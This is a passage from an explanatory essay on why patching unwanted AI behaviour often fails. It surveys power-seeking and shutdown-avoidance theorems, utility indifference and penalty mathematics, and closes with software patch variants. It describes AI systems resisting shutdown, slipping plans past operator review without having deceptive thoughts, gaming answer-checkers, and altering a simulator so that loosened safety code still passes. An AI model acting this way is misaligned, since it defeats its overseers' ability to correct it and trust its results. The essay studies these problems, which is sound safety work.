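If the robot in the example had nine rooms instead of two, staying on would be optimal in 90% of the possible assignments of rewards. If the designers forbade one room, the figure would fall only to eight in nine, or about 89%. If they instead closed one door to a room that has another door, the figure wouldn't change.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that two facts limit their results: learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and the agent can't observe the whole state of the world in most real tasks. They expect the main conclusions to carry over to these settings, but they haven't proved it. They also conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

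### How much this shows about a real agent

Designers don't assign rewards at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of an agent that values shutdown most. If we shuffled its values, it might well prefer to stay on, but it acts on the values it has. Arbital accepts the same point about instrumental convergence in general. If you treasure a particular oak tree, you won't cut it down for wood, even if doing so would serve most of the other goals you could have had.

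Thorstad also questions the theorem's reliance on counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's method, most reward functions would now favour entering Dreamland. If real agents would behave that way, designers could easily make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

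Thorstad's main target is the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it because he also cares about other people and the law. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), he adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, who will presumably use some judgment. He also thinks it odd to imagine an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't.

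In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a perfectly rational agent whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and asks what it would probably choose. In a single choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more actions, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. In one of his illustrations, the probabilities for three actions are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also finds that the agent is biased towards keeping its present desires and towards actions that give it more choices later.

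The last of these agrees with the theorem, since the robot that stays on gets to choose a room. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. His agent can care about how it reaches a result as well as the result. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi might not want to stop to gather resources, even if those resources would let it calculate more digits later. He also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people, but few try to become one because of the effort and the risk of failure.

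Others dispute parts of this argument. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which conflicts with Gallow's second bias. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the whole argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

Some researchers have tried to bring the theory closer to real systems. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, moves from optimal policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Krakovna and Kramar's argument that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if it has learned a goal compatible with its training. It also reports Turner's own caution that results about optimal policies may not apply to trained policies, which he argues don't optimize reward.

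These criticisms weaken predictions of catastrophe more than they weaken the argument about patches. The theorem is supposed to help us estimate how likely an unknown agent is to resist shutdown, and Thorstad and Gallow give good reasons to think that it helps little. But designers usually add a patch after seeing the unwanted behaviour. If an AI has deleted its shutdown function to keep working, they already know that it has the incentive to resist shutdown. They still need to find out whether it has another worthwhile way to act on that incentive, which a theorem about most reward functions can't show.

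### Deceptive results without deceptive thoughts

Designers might try to stop unwanted behaviour earlier by training an AI not to think about it. An argument in AI safety called *deep deceptiveness* holds that this may not be enough. If misleading its operators would help an AI with its task, that remains true after the AI is trained to avoid deceptive thoughts. An AI that is good at finding and using helpful facts may still benefit from this one.

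In a deliberately fanciful story, an AI sends instructions to a biology laboratory run by people. It notices that long lists of instructions lead to long delays, and it calculates a small risk that a very long list will tie up the laboratory for 200 years. The delays occur because the operators review the lists, but the AI can't consider how to avoid the review, because its training blocks such thoughts. When its thinking stalls, it restates the situation as an abstract network of points and connections, a method that has worked on other hard problems, and searches for a solution. The solution is to send the list on a particular weekday after a dozen or so smaller requests. This plan gets the list past the operators, although the AI never had a thought that its training would have blocked as deceptive.

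This is the nearest unblocked strategy problem applied to thoughts. The training forbids one class of thoughts, and the AI gets the same result from thoughts outside that class. The designers can't simply forbid those too, because the AI needs them for ordinary work. For example, the same abstract method helps it play strategy games.

Critics reply that the story gives the AI a real aim for its laboratory work but only a set of reflexes against deception. If it also cared about honesty, it would use its intelligence to look for ways its plans might mislead people. The two aims can remain in balance if, for example, the AI's score is $\log A + \log B$, where $A$ is its progress in the laboratory and $B$ is its honesty. The score falls without limit as either quantity approaches zero, so the AI has a reason to preserve both.

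This shows that such an AI is possible, but not how to train one. A concrete result, such as a working protein, is easier to reward than honesty, which takes many forms. Punishing an AI for deception also punishes it for getting caught, so it may learn only to avoid getting caught.

Another reply treats deception as an effect on people instead of a kind of thought. An AI can predict that a plan will leave its operators with a false belief and count that against the plan, regardless of how it came up with the plan. This outcome ban works only if the AI predicts the outcome correctly and gives it enough weight.

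The computer scientist Charles Ofria's work with simulated organisms in 2000 shows both the problem and a possible remedy. He wanted to limit how fast the organisms replicated, so after each mutation he measured the new organism's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to pause replication during the test and resume it afterwards. When he made the test harder to recognize, they began to speed up at random, so some got through. He finally succeeded by monitoring replication as it happened and removing organisms that became faster than their ancestors.

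The organisms had no thoughts to suppress, so a ban on deceptive thinking would have achieved nothing. Measuring the unwanted outcome directly worked. But Ofria could delete a fast organism before it did any harm, whereas designers may not notice a powerful AI's mistake in time to prevent harm.

### Removing the reason

Designers could also change the goal so that the AI gains nothing by avoiding shutdown. In 2015, the AI researcher Nate Soares and his colleagues examined a proposal of this kind called *utility indifference*. The AI has one score, $U_N$, for normal operation and another, $U_S$, for shutting down properly after someone presses the button. The designers add a correction to the shutdown score that makes up for whatever the AI expects to lose:

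$$\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

Here $a$ is what the AI does before anyone has decided whether to press the button. If $p$ is the probability of a press after that action, the AI's expected score is

$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] + p\left(\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}, a] + \theta(a)\right) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a]$$

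The probability $p$ has dropped out, so the AI gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. In the earlier example, where continuing was worth 1,000 points and stopping 200, the correction is 800 points. The AI expects 1,000 points either way, so deleting the shutdown function would only lose it one point for the effort.

This differs from a patch because it removes the advantage shared by all the ways an AI might prevent a press, so the designers don't need to list them. But an AI that doesn't mind whether the button works has no reason to maintain it. If the wires inside the button are worth one point as spare parts, the AI will take them. It may also build helper machines for its ordinary work and have no reason to make them obey the button.

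The formula also makes the AI choose its actions as if nobody will press the button, since only that case remains in its expected score. It could therefore start a chemical process that is safe only under the AI's supervision, even if it knows that someone will probably shut it down in an hour.

The designers could add separate penalties for dismantling the button, building disobedient helpers, and leaving dangerous work unfinished, but then they would be patching again. They also have to define a proper shutdown in $U_S$, and the subagent in Arbital's story shows how easily an AI can be "off" while its work continues. The method also assumes that designers can write the correction into the formula the AI uses to choose its actions. Nobody writes such a formula for a language model, whose tendencies come from training.

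### Aims and habits in current models

It is still unclear whether trained models have incentives like these. *The Veto Variable* calls it an open empirical question whether the most advanced ones represent shutdown internally as a bad outcome. A model may do something unwanted because it serves an aim that persists across tasks, or because training strengthened a habit that certain situations trigger. A model with a persistent aim has a reason to look for another route when designers close one, while a model with a local habit may stop or keep trying the closed route. The gridworld models that stepped back and forth over one arrow tile look more like models with a habit, since completing laps would have earned them slightly more reward.

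EleutherAI has some evidence on how widely such tendencies spread. Its researchers assembled about 750 coding problems, along with answer-checking programs that contained 26 kinds of exploitable flaw. They trained models on examples that exploited 13 of these flaws, then tested them on the other 13. The models included Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, which come from different families.

| After training on 13 kinds of exploit | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3 32B |
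|---|---|---|
| New exploits found when asked to look for them | About 35% | About 35% |
| New exploits used without being asked | About 25% | Under 5% |

The two models were about equally able to find new exploits, so a difference in ability doesn't explain the second row. Qwen 3 seems to have learned something close to a local habit, which hardly affected its behaviour on unfamiliar flaws. In GPT-OSS the tendency to cheat spread, as it would if the model had acquired a general aim of passing the check. But a broad habit, such as paying more attention to the checking program than to the problem, could explain this too. The researchers taught the models to cheat by showing them examples, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary training would produce the tendency.

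Researchers could test whether a model has an aim or just a broad habit by closing a flaw it already exploits and seeing whether it does extra work to find another. In 2026, AI developers reported that agents had taken another route after a safeguard closed the first, though these cases did not come from such experiments.

An agent can do even that without aiming to defeat safeguards. Developers want agents to keep trying when a program crashes or a website doesn't load, and training rewards them for it. An agent that has learned to get past every obstacle may try to get past safeguards too. As in the laboratory story, the habit that causes the trouble also makes the agent useful, so designers can't just train it away. They would have to teach the agent which obstacles to leave in place.

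## Mathematical models of added constraints and penalties

Whether a patch works depends partly on quantities that mathematics can describe, such as the size of a penalty, the extent of a ban, and how quickly scores fall as plans become less like the forbidden one. Let $x$ stand for an option, such as a plan or a way of behaving. The proxy objective gives it a score $U(x)$, while $V(x)$ is its true value to the designers. The patch describes a set $B$ of banned options. Under a constraint, the system chooses the option outside $B$ with the highest $U(x)$. Under a penalty of size $\lambda$, it chooses the option with the highest value of

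$$U(x) - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}_B(x)$$

where $\mathbf{1}_B(x)$ is 1 for banned options and 0 for all others. $V$ doesn't appear in either rule. What the designers really want affects the system's choice only through the proxy they write and the options they think to put in $B$.

### When a penalty works like a ban

As the earlier example showed, a plan worth 250 still scores 150 after a penalty of 100. If the best permitted plan scores 120, the penalized plan still ranks higher. Only a penalty above 130, the difference between the two plans' original scores, prevents this, and any such penalty has the same effect as an outright ban.

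*A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) defines a penalty as *exact* if the penalized problem has the same best solutions as the constrained one once the penalty's weight exceeds some threshold.

Often the penalty grows with the size of the violation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Monte Carlo Policy Gradient Method with Local Search for Binary Optimization*, prove that an exact penalty exists when every variable can take only two values, which makes the number of options finite. In the terms used here, the weight has to satisfy

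$$\lambda > \frac{\text{best score overall} - \text{best permitted score}}{\text{smallest possible violation}}$$

For example, if the rule forbids pallets in front of a fire exit, the smallest violation is one pallet, and a penalty of more than 130 per pallet is enough. If a pallet could block the exit by any fraction of its width, the smallest violation could be arbitrarily close to zero, and the formula would give no finite threshold.

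A threshold may still exist if tiny violations bring only tiny gains. Suppose an AI earns 3 points for each kilogram it carries above a 50-kilogram limit. If the penalty is 2 points per kilogram, the AI gains by exceeding the limit, but at 4 points it stops at 50. With several limits, according to *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011), the penalty per unit of violation must exceed the largest *Lagrange multiplier*, which measures how fast the best attainable score improves as a limit is loosened. If the penalty is instead $\lambda$ times the square of the excess weight, the first few grams add almost no penalty, and the AI exceeds the limit by $3/(2\lambda)$ kilograms, however large $\lambda$ is.

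These thresholds depend on the scores of plans the designers may not know about. If the AI becomes able to carry out a banned plan worth 500, the penalty in the first example must exceed 380 instead of 130. Designers can avoid this by capping the score. If every plan scores between 0 and 100, a flat penalty of more than 100 always works as a ban.

An exact penalty does no more than a ban would, so it has the same gaps. Even if the system never breaks a rule, the designers still have to make the rule cover enough of the bad solutions.

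### How wide a ban has to be

A simple calculation shows how much a ban around one option has to cover. It is an illustration with invented figures, not a result from the literature. Suppose we can measure how different two options are as a distance, and $U$ changes by at most $L$ points per unit of distance. The best option is $x^*$, and the designers ban everything less than a distance $r$ from it. If some option lies exactly at the edge of the ban, it remains available, so

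$$\max_{x \notin B} U(x) \;\ge\; U(x^*) - Lr$$

Suppose $x^*$ scores 100, $L$ is 5 and $r$ is 2. The option at the edge of the ban scores at least $100 - 5 \times 2 = 90$, so the system's next choice will also score at least 90. If the best acceptable option scores 70, that next choice will be unacceptable. The ban can work only if $100 - 5r$ is no more than 70, so the radius must be at least 6.

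A radius of 6 may not be enough either. $L$ is the fastest rate at which the score can fall, and in some directions the score may fall by only 1 point per unit. The ban would then have to extend 30 units in those directions. But a wider ban may remove good options. The best acceptable option must be at least 6 units from $x^*$, since the score can't fall from 100 to 70 over a shorter distance. If that option is 8 units away, a ban with a radius of 10 removes it.

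This makes one premise of the nearest unblocked strategy argument more precise: that options similar to a high-scoring one also score well. It doesn't prove that the system's next choice will be close to its last, because a very different plan might score 95 and beat every option just outside the ban.

### How many small bans it takes

Designers might prefer to add narrow bans one at a time. Suppose plans differ only in a number $x$, and a plan scores $100 - 5|x|$. Each time the system chooses a plan, the designers ban every plan less than 2 units from it. The system first chooses 0, then 2, −2, 4 and −4. After those five bans, no remaining plan scores more than 70.

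Real plans can vary in many independent ways, such as timing, location and materials. Each is a dimension, and the volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions is proportional to its radius raised to the power $d$. If the bad region is a ball with twice the radius of each ban, it has $2^d$ times the volume, so covering it takes at least $2^d$ bans. In the example, the bad region extends at least 6 units from the optimum, three times the radius of a ban, so covering it takes at least $3^d$ bans.

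| Dimensions | Minimum bans, region twice as wide as a ban | Minimum bans, region three times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | About 3.5 billion |

The actual numbers are usually higher because round banned regions have to overlap to leave no gaps. In two dimensions, for example, it takes seven discs to cover a disc of twice their radius, even though its area is only four times theirs.

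The formula gives no useful information when similar options can have very different scores, as with a combination lock, because $L$ is then too large. With $L = 50$, the option at the edge of the ban might score 0, and one small ban could be enough. The number of dimensions can also be smaller than it looks. If plans have 20 recorded features that vary in only two independent ways, the minimum is four bans instead of a million.

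More importantly, the exponential count assumes round bans, each covering one bad example and whatever closely resembles it. Designers who can describe the whole bad region, as in the rule to keep the fire exit clear, need only one ban.

Distance can also be a poor indicator of where a proxy is wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example with three possible outputs, all worthless, one of which the proxy wrongly values at 1 point. A system that produces each output equally often has an average error of 1/3. A small shift towards the overrated output raises the average error to 0.4, but a shift about 20 times as large away from it lowers the error to 0.15.

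#### Counting information instead of bans

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a similar argument by counting information. They accept that designers can usually patch a reward to rule out any failure they have identified, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list. In one of their examples, an AI maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

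Their theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain if a very capable agent is to optimize it safely. In simplified form,

$$\text{bits of information} \;\ge\; \frac{K}{p}$$

Here $K$ depends on how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The agent may face many different environments, and $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over them, that it could bring about any one outcome. If $p$ is small, any single safe outcome the designers describe will probably be unattainable, so they have to describe many alternatives.

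Whether this minimum is impractically high depends on $K$ and $p$. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and optimizing an unrelated goal yields about 0.01, including the theorem's allowance for variation, $K$ is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to be far more demanding. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of these descriptions.

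The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is bad gives no information about the others. The nearest unblocked strategy argument relies on almost the opposite assumption, that similar options tend to be bad for the same reason. Marklund and colleagues extend their result to groups of outcomes that share the same value. They argue that grouping may not help much, but they assume that either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are. In practice, it should be much easier to bring about some outcome in which the lights stay on than any particular one.

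### When the proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* examines a more specific kind of error, in which the robot's proxy counts only some of the attributes of the world that people value. More of any attribute is better for people, and the proxy likewise increases with each attribute it counts. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes.

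Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it and use the resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

The harm depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. In Neth's model of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, where $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ and neither could fall below zero, an optimizer that counted only happiness ended with a total utility of about 4.25. If beauty can instead fall to −10, the optimizer will lower it all the way to raise happiness from about 4.25 to 4.32, and total utility will fall to about −5.7.

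The main theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives the condition under which such losses have no limit. Roughly, any change to the world must become impossible or undesirable if taken far enough. This typically holds when each further increase in an attribute adds less value or takes more resources than the last. Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy, and one way of optimizing it, that avoids this result.

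A patch can work well in this model. Suppose the designers forbid any state with less than 3 units of beauty. The optimizer stops at 3 and produces about 3.58 units of happiness, for a total of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. If the proxy omits 20 attributes, the designers need 20 minimum levels rather than a million bans. But until they have set all 20, the optimizer can keep taking resources from the unprotected attributes. They also have to measure each attribute, which is the difficulty Neth pointed out.

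#### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting people replace the proxy at regular intervals or turn the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the robot does great damage to an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone can respond. The only safe choice is therefore to turn it off immediately.

The results improve if the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for the ones it counts. People should then tell it to increase the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is roughly how much utility an extra unit of resources would buy:

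$$\text{sensitivity of attribute } i = \frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

In this formula only, $U$ is people's true utility. $s_i$ is the level of attribute $i$, and $C$ measures the use of resources.

Suppose the world has 2 units of happiness and 4 of beauty, which uses all the available resources. An extra unit of resources would add four times as much utility if used for happiness rather than beauty. People therefore tell the robot to increase happiness, and it takes the resources from beauty. When there are about 3.32 units of each, an extra unit of resources would add the same utility either way. If people turn the robot off then, utility will have risen from 6 to 6.64. If they wait too long, they will lose more than they gained.

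The guarantee therefore holds only if people know which attributes matter most at the moment, the robot doesn't change the world faster than they can react, and it doesn't prevent them from changing its goal. The AI in the shutdown example had a reason to violate the last condition.

Another approach is to keep the omitted attributes fixed. If the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. The strongest result comes from combining this approach with updates. At each step, the robot trades off only the most and least sensitive attributes, holding the rest fixed, and the process converges to the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to hold a large and unknown set of attributes constant.

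### Whether an imperfect proxy can be safe

A proxy can also mention every attribute but weigh them too simply. Neth raised this as a limitation of the model, according to Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study reward functions in general, so their results cover proxies of this kind too. For a true reward and a proxy, the strict definition of *hackable* mentioned earlier requires two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

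$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected totals of the two rewards. If no such policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*, and improving the proxy score can never make the true result worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply decides whether to clean each room.

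That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, so its true value and proxy value are both 0.6. Another policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time. Its true value is 1.5, but its proxy value is only 0.5, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that hackable proxies are almost unavoidable in any environment with finitely many states and actions. If we consider all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. The result still holds if we consider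 only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

Adding a penalty for particular actions produces another reward function, so the theorem applies to the patched proxy too. The patched proxy is still hackable unless it ranks every policy correctly. Banning one policy and its close neighbours doesn't avoid the problem either, because the remaining policies can still vary in every direction.

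However, a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to reward hacking. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks just one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference between them is tiny or the agent would never find them. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that the proxy would underrate that policy. To predict whether a patch will fail, we need to know which policy the system will choose next, which we can't derive from the theorem.

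#### A finite list of policies

The result is more encouraging if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that there is then an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this theorem, which fails if the policies' expected numbers of visits to each state and action all lie on one line, because any reward then ranks the policies in one order, in the reverse order, or as all equal.

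But such a proxy may not be very useful. The proof constructs it by gradually changing the true reward until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. The proxy may differ from the true reward only by treating those two policies as equally good, so it could be just as difficult to specify.

#### Small errors with large effects

Cross and colleagues ask how accurate a proxy must be to rule out the worst outcomes. In their simplest model, people and the agent each give every state of the world a value from 0 to 1. The only guarantee is that the two disagree on at most a certain fraction of states. If people consider no state perfect, one wrong value can cause disaster, because the agent might give the worst state a value of 1. If people consider some states perfect, disaster would require the agent to undervalue all of those as well as overvalue the worst one, so the proxy can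 safely contain more errors.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting causes a crash. The agent's values match for the first three settings, but it values the crash at 1. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and a mistake about one of them could have the same effect.

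This example shows that a nearly perfect proxy can be disastrous, but not that the disaster would still happen after a patch. If someone forbids the crash setting, the agent chooses the setting that people like best. The nearest unblocked strategy problem arises only when the proxy has several errors and ranks another bad option just below the first.

An error in the proxy can be small in size as well as rare. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy is correct except that it slightly rewards a state that is useful only as a step towards the goal. Suppose, using invented figures, that reaching the goal earns 100 points but takes 1,000 steps each time, while the intermediate state earns 5 points per step. The agent would average about 0.1 points per step by pursuing the goal and 5 by staying in the intermediate state, so it would never move on. Deleting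 the mistaken reward would solve the problem, but forbidding the agent to stay in that exact state might lead it to a similar one that also earns the reward.

#### Looser definitions and wrong predictions

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking less strictly, by comparing the optimized policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that, under its assumptions, its repaired proxy can't be hacked under a nearly identical definition. A repaired proxy can therefore improve on present behaviour without ranking every policy correctly.

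An agent with the right goal can still make bad choices if it mispredicts the results of its actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the work on hackability to such errors. It proves that, on large sets of policies, two world models will almost always rank some pair of policies differently. Unlike with rewards, restricting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee a useful exception. The paper does show that errors stay within a chosen tolerance if the agent plans over a short enough period. Prediction errors matter for outcome bans because they may lead an AI to break a ban without expecting to.

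### Constraints on expected cost

Skalse and colleagues mention constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative to relying on reward alone. Its usual mathematical model is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards as it goes. The constrained version also gives each action a cost and sets a limit on the expected total:

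$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le c$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ is the expected cost, and $c$ is the limit. Designers can add further costs, each with its own limit. No amount of reward makes it acceptable to exceed a limit, and the designers don't have to decide how much reward to subtract for a violation.

Suppose a warehouse AI has two routines. The safe one earns 60 points a day and never blocks the fire exit. The fast one earns 100 points a day and blocks it once a day. If the designers allow an average of 0.25 blockages a day, the AI does best by using the fast routine at random on one day in four, which earns an average of 70 points a day. A fixed penalty for each blockage can't reliably produce this result. If the penalty is below 40 points, the AI always uses the fast routine, and if it is above 40, the AI always uses the safe one. At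 exactly 40, both routines score the same, so any mix of them is equally good. But if the designers penalize only the amount by which the average exceeds 0.25, any penalty above 40 points per blockage leads to the same behavior as the limit.

An agent that solves this problem correctly is guaranteed to stay within the limit only on average. It could keep the exit clear for 99 days and block it 25 times on the hundredth. If the designers allow no blockages, there may be no policy that satisfies the constraint, since almost every action carries some risk of one. An agent that has to learn how the warehouse works may also exceed the limit while it is learning, or afterwards if its predictions are wrong.

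The guarantee also covers only what the designers count as a cost, so a cost on pallets alone leaves the AI free to use crates. The designers still need a description that covers the crates, but it doesn't have to be as accurate as a proxy for everything people value would have to be. They can deliberately make it too broad to avoid missing a harmful plan. The cost will then apply to some harmless plans too, which makes the AI less useful, so the description must still leave the AI enough ways to do its work.

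## Incomplete software patches and the attacks that follow them

Software companies have released thousands of patches, and attackers often look for ways around them. The results of these attempts show how often a fix leaves a similar attack open. "Patch" has a wider meaning in software, where it is any change to a program's code that fixes a fault, so a software patch can repair the cause of a fault instead of only forbidding one way to exploit it.

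### How a patch can miss the flaw

Suppose a bank has a routine that fetches account statements but doesn't check who is asking. A researcher reports that anyone can read a stranger's statements through the bank's website. The bank adds a check to the website, which blocks the method the researcher reported. But the bank's phone app uses the same routine, so an attacker can still get the statements that way.

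The bank has fixed one instance of the problem. To fix the root cause, it would put the check in the routine itself, which would protect the statements however a request arrives. Even then, another routine, such as one that fetches scanned cheques, might contain the same mistake. The bank could remove this whole class of mistakes by redesigning its database to refuse any request without proof of the customer's identity. If a programmer then forgot the check, the routine would fetch nothing instead of leaking data.

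Maddie Stone studied real cases for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone (2021) calls a patch *correct* if it stops all exploitation of a flaw and *comprehensive* if it applies the fix everywhere it is needed. A complete patch must be both. Stone writes that vendors often block only the path shown in the demonstration they receive, and that the researchers who report flaws often don't check the patch afterwards.

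One of Stone's examples is a flaw in Windows that let a message control where a printing program copied data in memory. Microsoft's June 2020 patch changed how the message specified the locations, but the message could still specify unsafe ones. In January 2021, Microsoft released a fuller patch, which checks that every copy stays within the memory belonging to the message.

Patches fail for other reasons too. Stone (2022) describes an iPhone fix that checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. Developers of WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, fixed a flaw in 2013 but accidentally undid the fix in 2016, and attackers were exploiting the flaw by 2022. Google replaced an incomplete fix in its Chrome browser with a more cautious one, which introduced another vulnerability.

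### How often attackers use variants

Project Zero counted *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available, and then checked how many were variants of known flaws.

| Period | Zero-days detected and disclosed | Variants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | At least 9 | At least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counts 17 variants for the whole of 2022, eight of which resembled flaws that attackers had already exploited in 2020 or 2021. According to Stone, one group of attackers exploited four flaws of the same type in Internet Explorer within about two years, using the same method each time.

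Project Zero had no exact test for a variant. Its reviews count flaws "closely related" to earlier ones, and Stone acknowledges that some of the comparisons are debatable. The category also includes flaws that are not examples of the nearest unblocked strategy problem. At least two of the 17 variants in 2022 became possible because someone had undone an earlier fix. One of the six in 2020 was in Apple's font software and resembled a flaw that a researcher had reported to Microsoft six years before. Both companies had built on the same old Adobe program, but nobody had patched Apple's version, so the attackers had no patch to get around.

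The sample is also biased because it contains only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed. Defenders who have just studied one flaw may be more likely to notice a similar one, while an attack that uses something entirely new may go unseen for years. Google gives four possible reasons for the rise since 2020. Defenders may have become better at recognizing variants or at detecting attacks that use them, attackers may be using more variants, or vendors may be fixing flaws less thoroughly. Google thinks the rise probably comes from a combination of these.

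These percentages also don't measure how often patches fail. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects and found that 7% did not completely remedy the flaw. The two results are compatible because attackers don't choose patches at random. Suppose vendors release 1,000 fixes, of which 70 are incomplete, and attackers then exploit 40 flaws, 16 of which come from those 70 fixes. Then 40% of the exploited flaws are variants, although 93% of the fixes worked. An optimizer is selective in the same way, so a low overall failure rate among patches offers limited reassurance.

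*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), which has the latest counts from Google's threat intelligence group, reports 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. It doesn't say how many were variants, so we can't tell from it whether their share has changed since 2022. Its totals also aren't comparable with Project Zero's, since it puts every year from 2021 between 60 and 100, whereas Project Zero's earlier review counted 41 for 2022. A higher count doesn't necessarily mean that security is worse. Some attacks in 2025 combined three or more flaws to reach a single goal, partly because vendors had made simpler attacks harder.

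### The SharePoint patches of July 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization. In its regular update for July 2025, Microsoft patched two flaws in the version that customers run on their own servers. On 19 July it warned that attackers were breaking into those servers. GCVE's *Microsoft Sharepoint* (2025) preserves an early version of the warning. It shows that Microsoft described the attacks as exploiting "a variant" of one of the flaws and had not yet patched that variant.

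The later version, Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025), says the July update only "partially addressed" the vulnerabilities under attack. By 21 July, Microsoft had released new updates for every supported version of SharePoint. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports that Microsoft described these as having "more robust protections" than the first ones. Microsoft also told customers to replace the cryptographic keys on their servers, since installing a patch doesn't undo what an attacker has already done.

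Microsoft dropped the word "variant" from its description and told The Hacker News that the current text was correct. Its guidance shows that the first fix was incomplete, but not why. Microsoft may have blocked only one path to each flaw, or it may have tried to repair the root cause and made a mistake.

### Evidence that patching makes progress

If every patch just moved the problem elsewhere, patching would not noticeably reduce the number of flaws in old software. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested this with OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security a high priority. They identified the flaws already present in the May 1998 version and recorded when people reported each one, up to November 2005.

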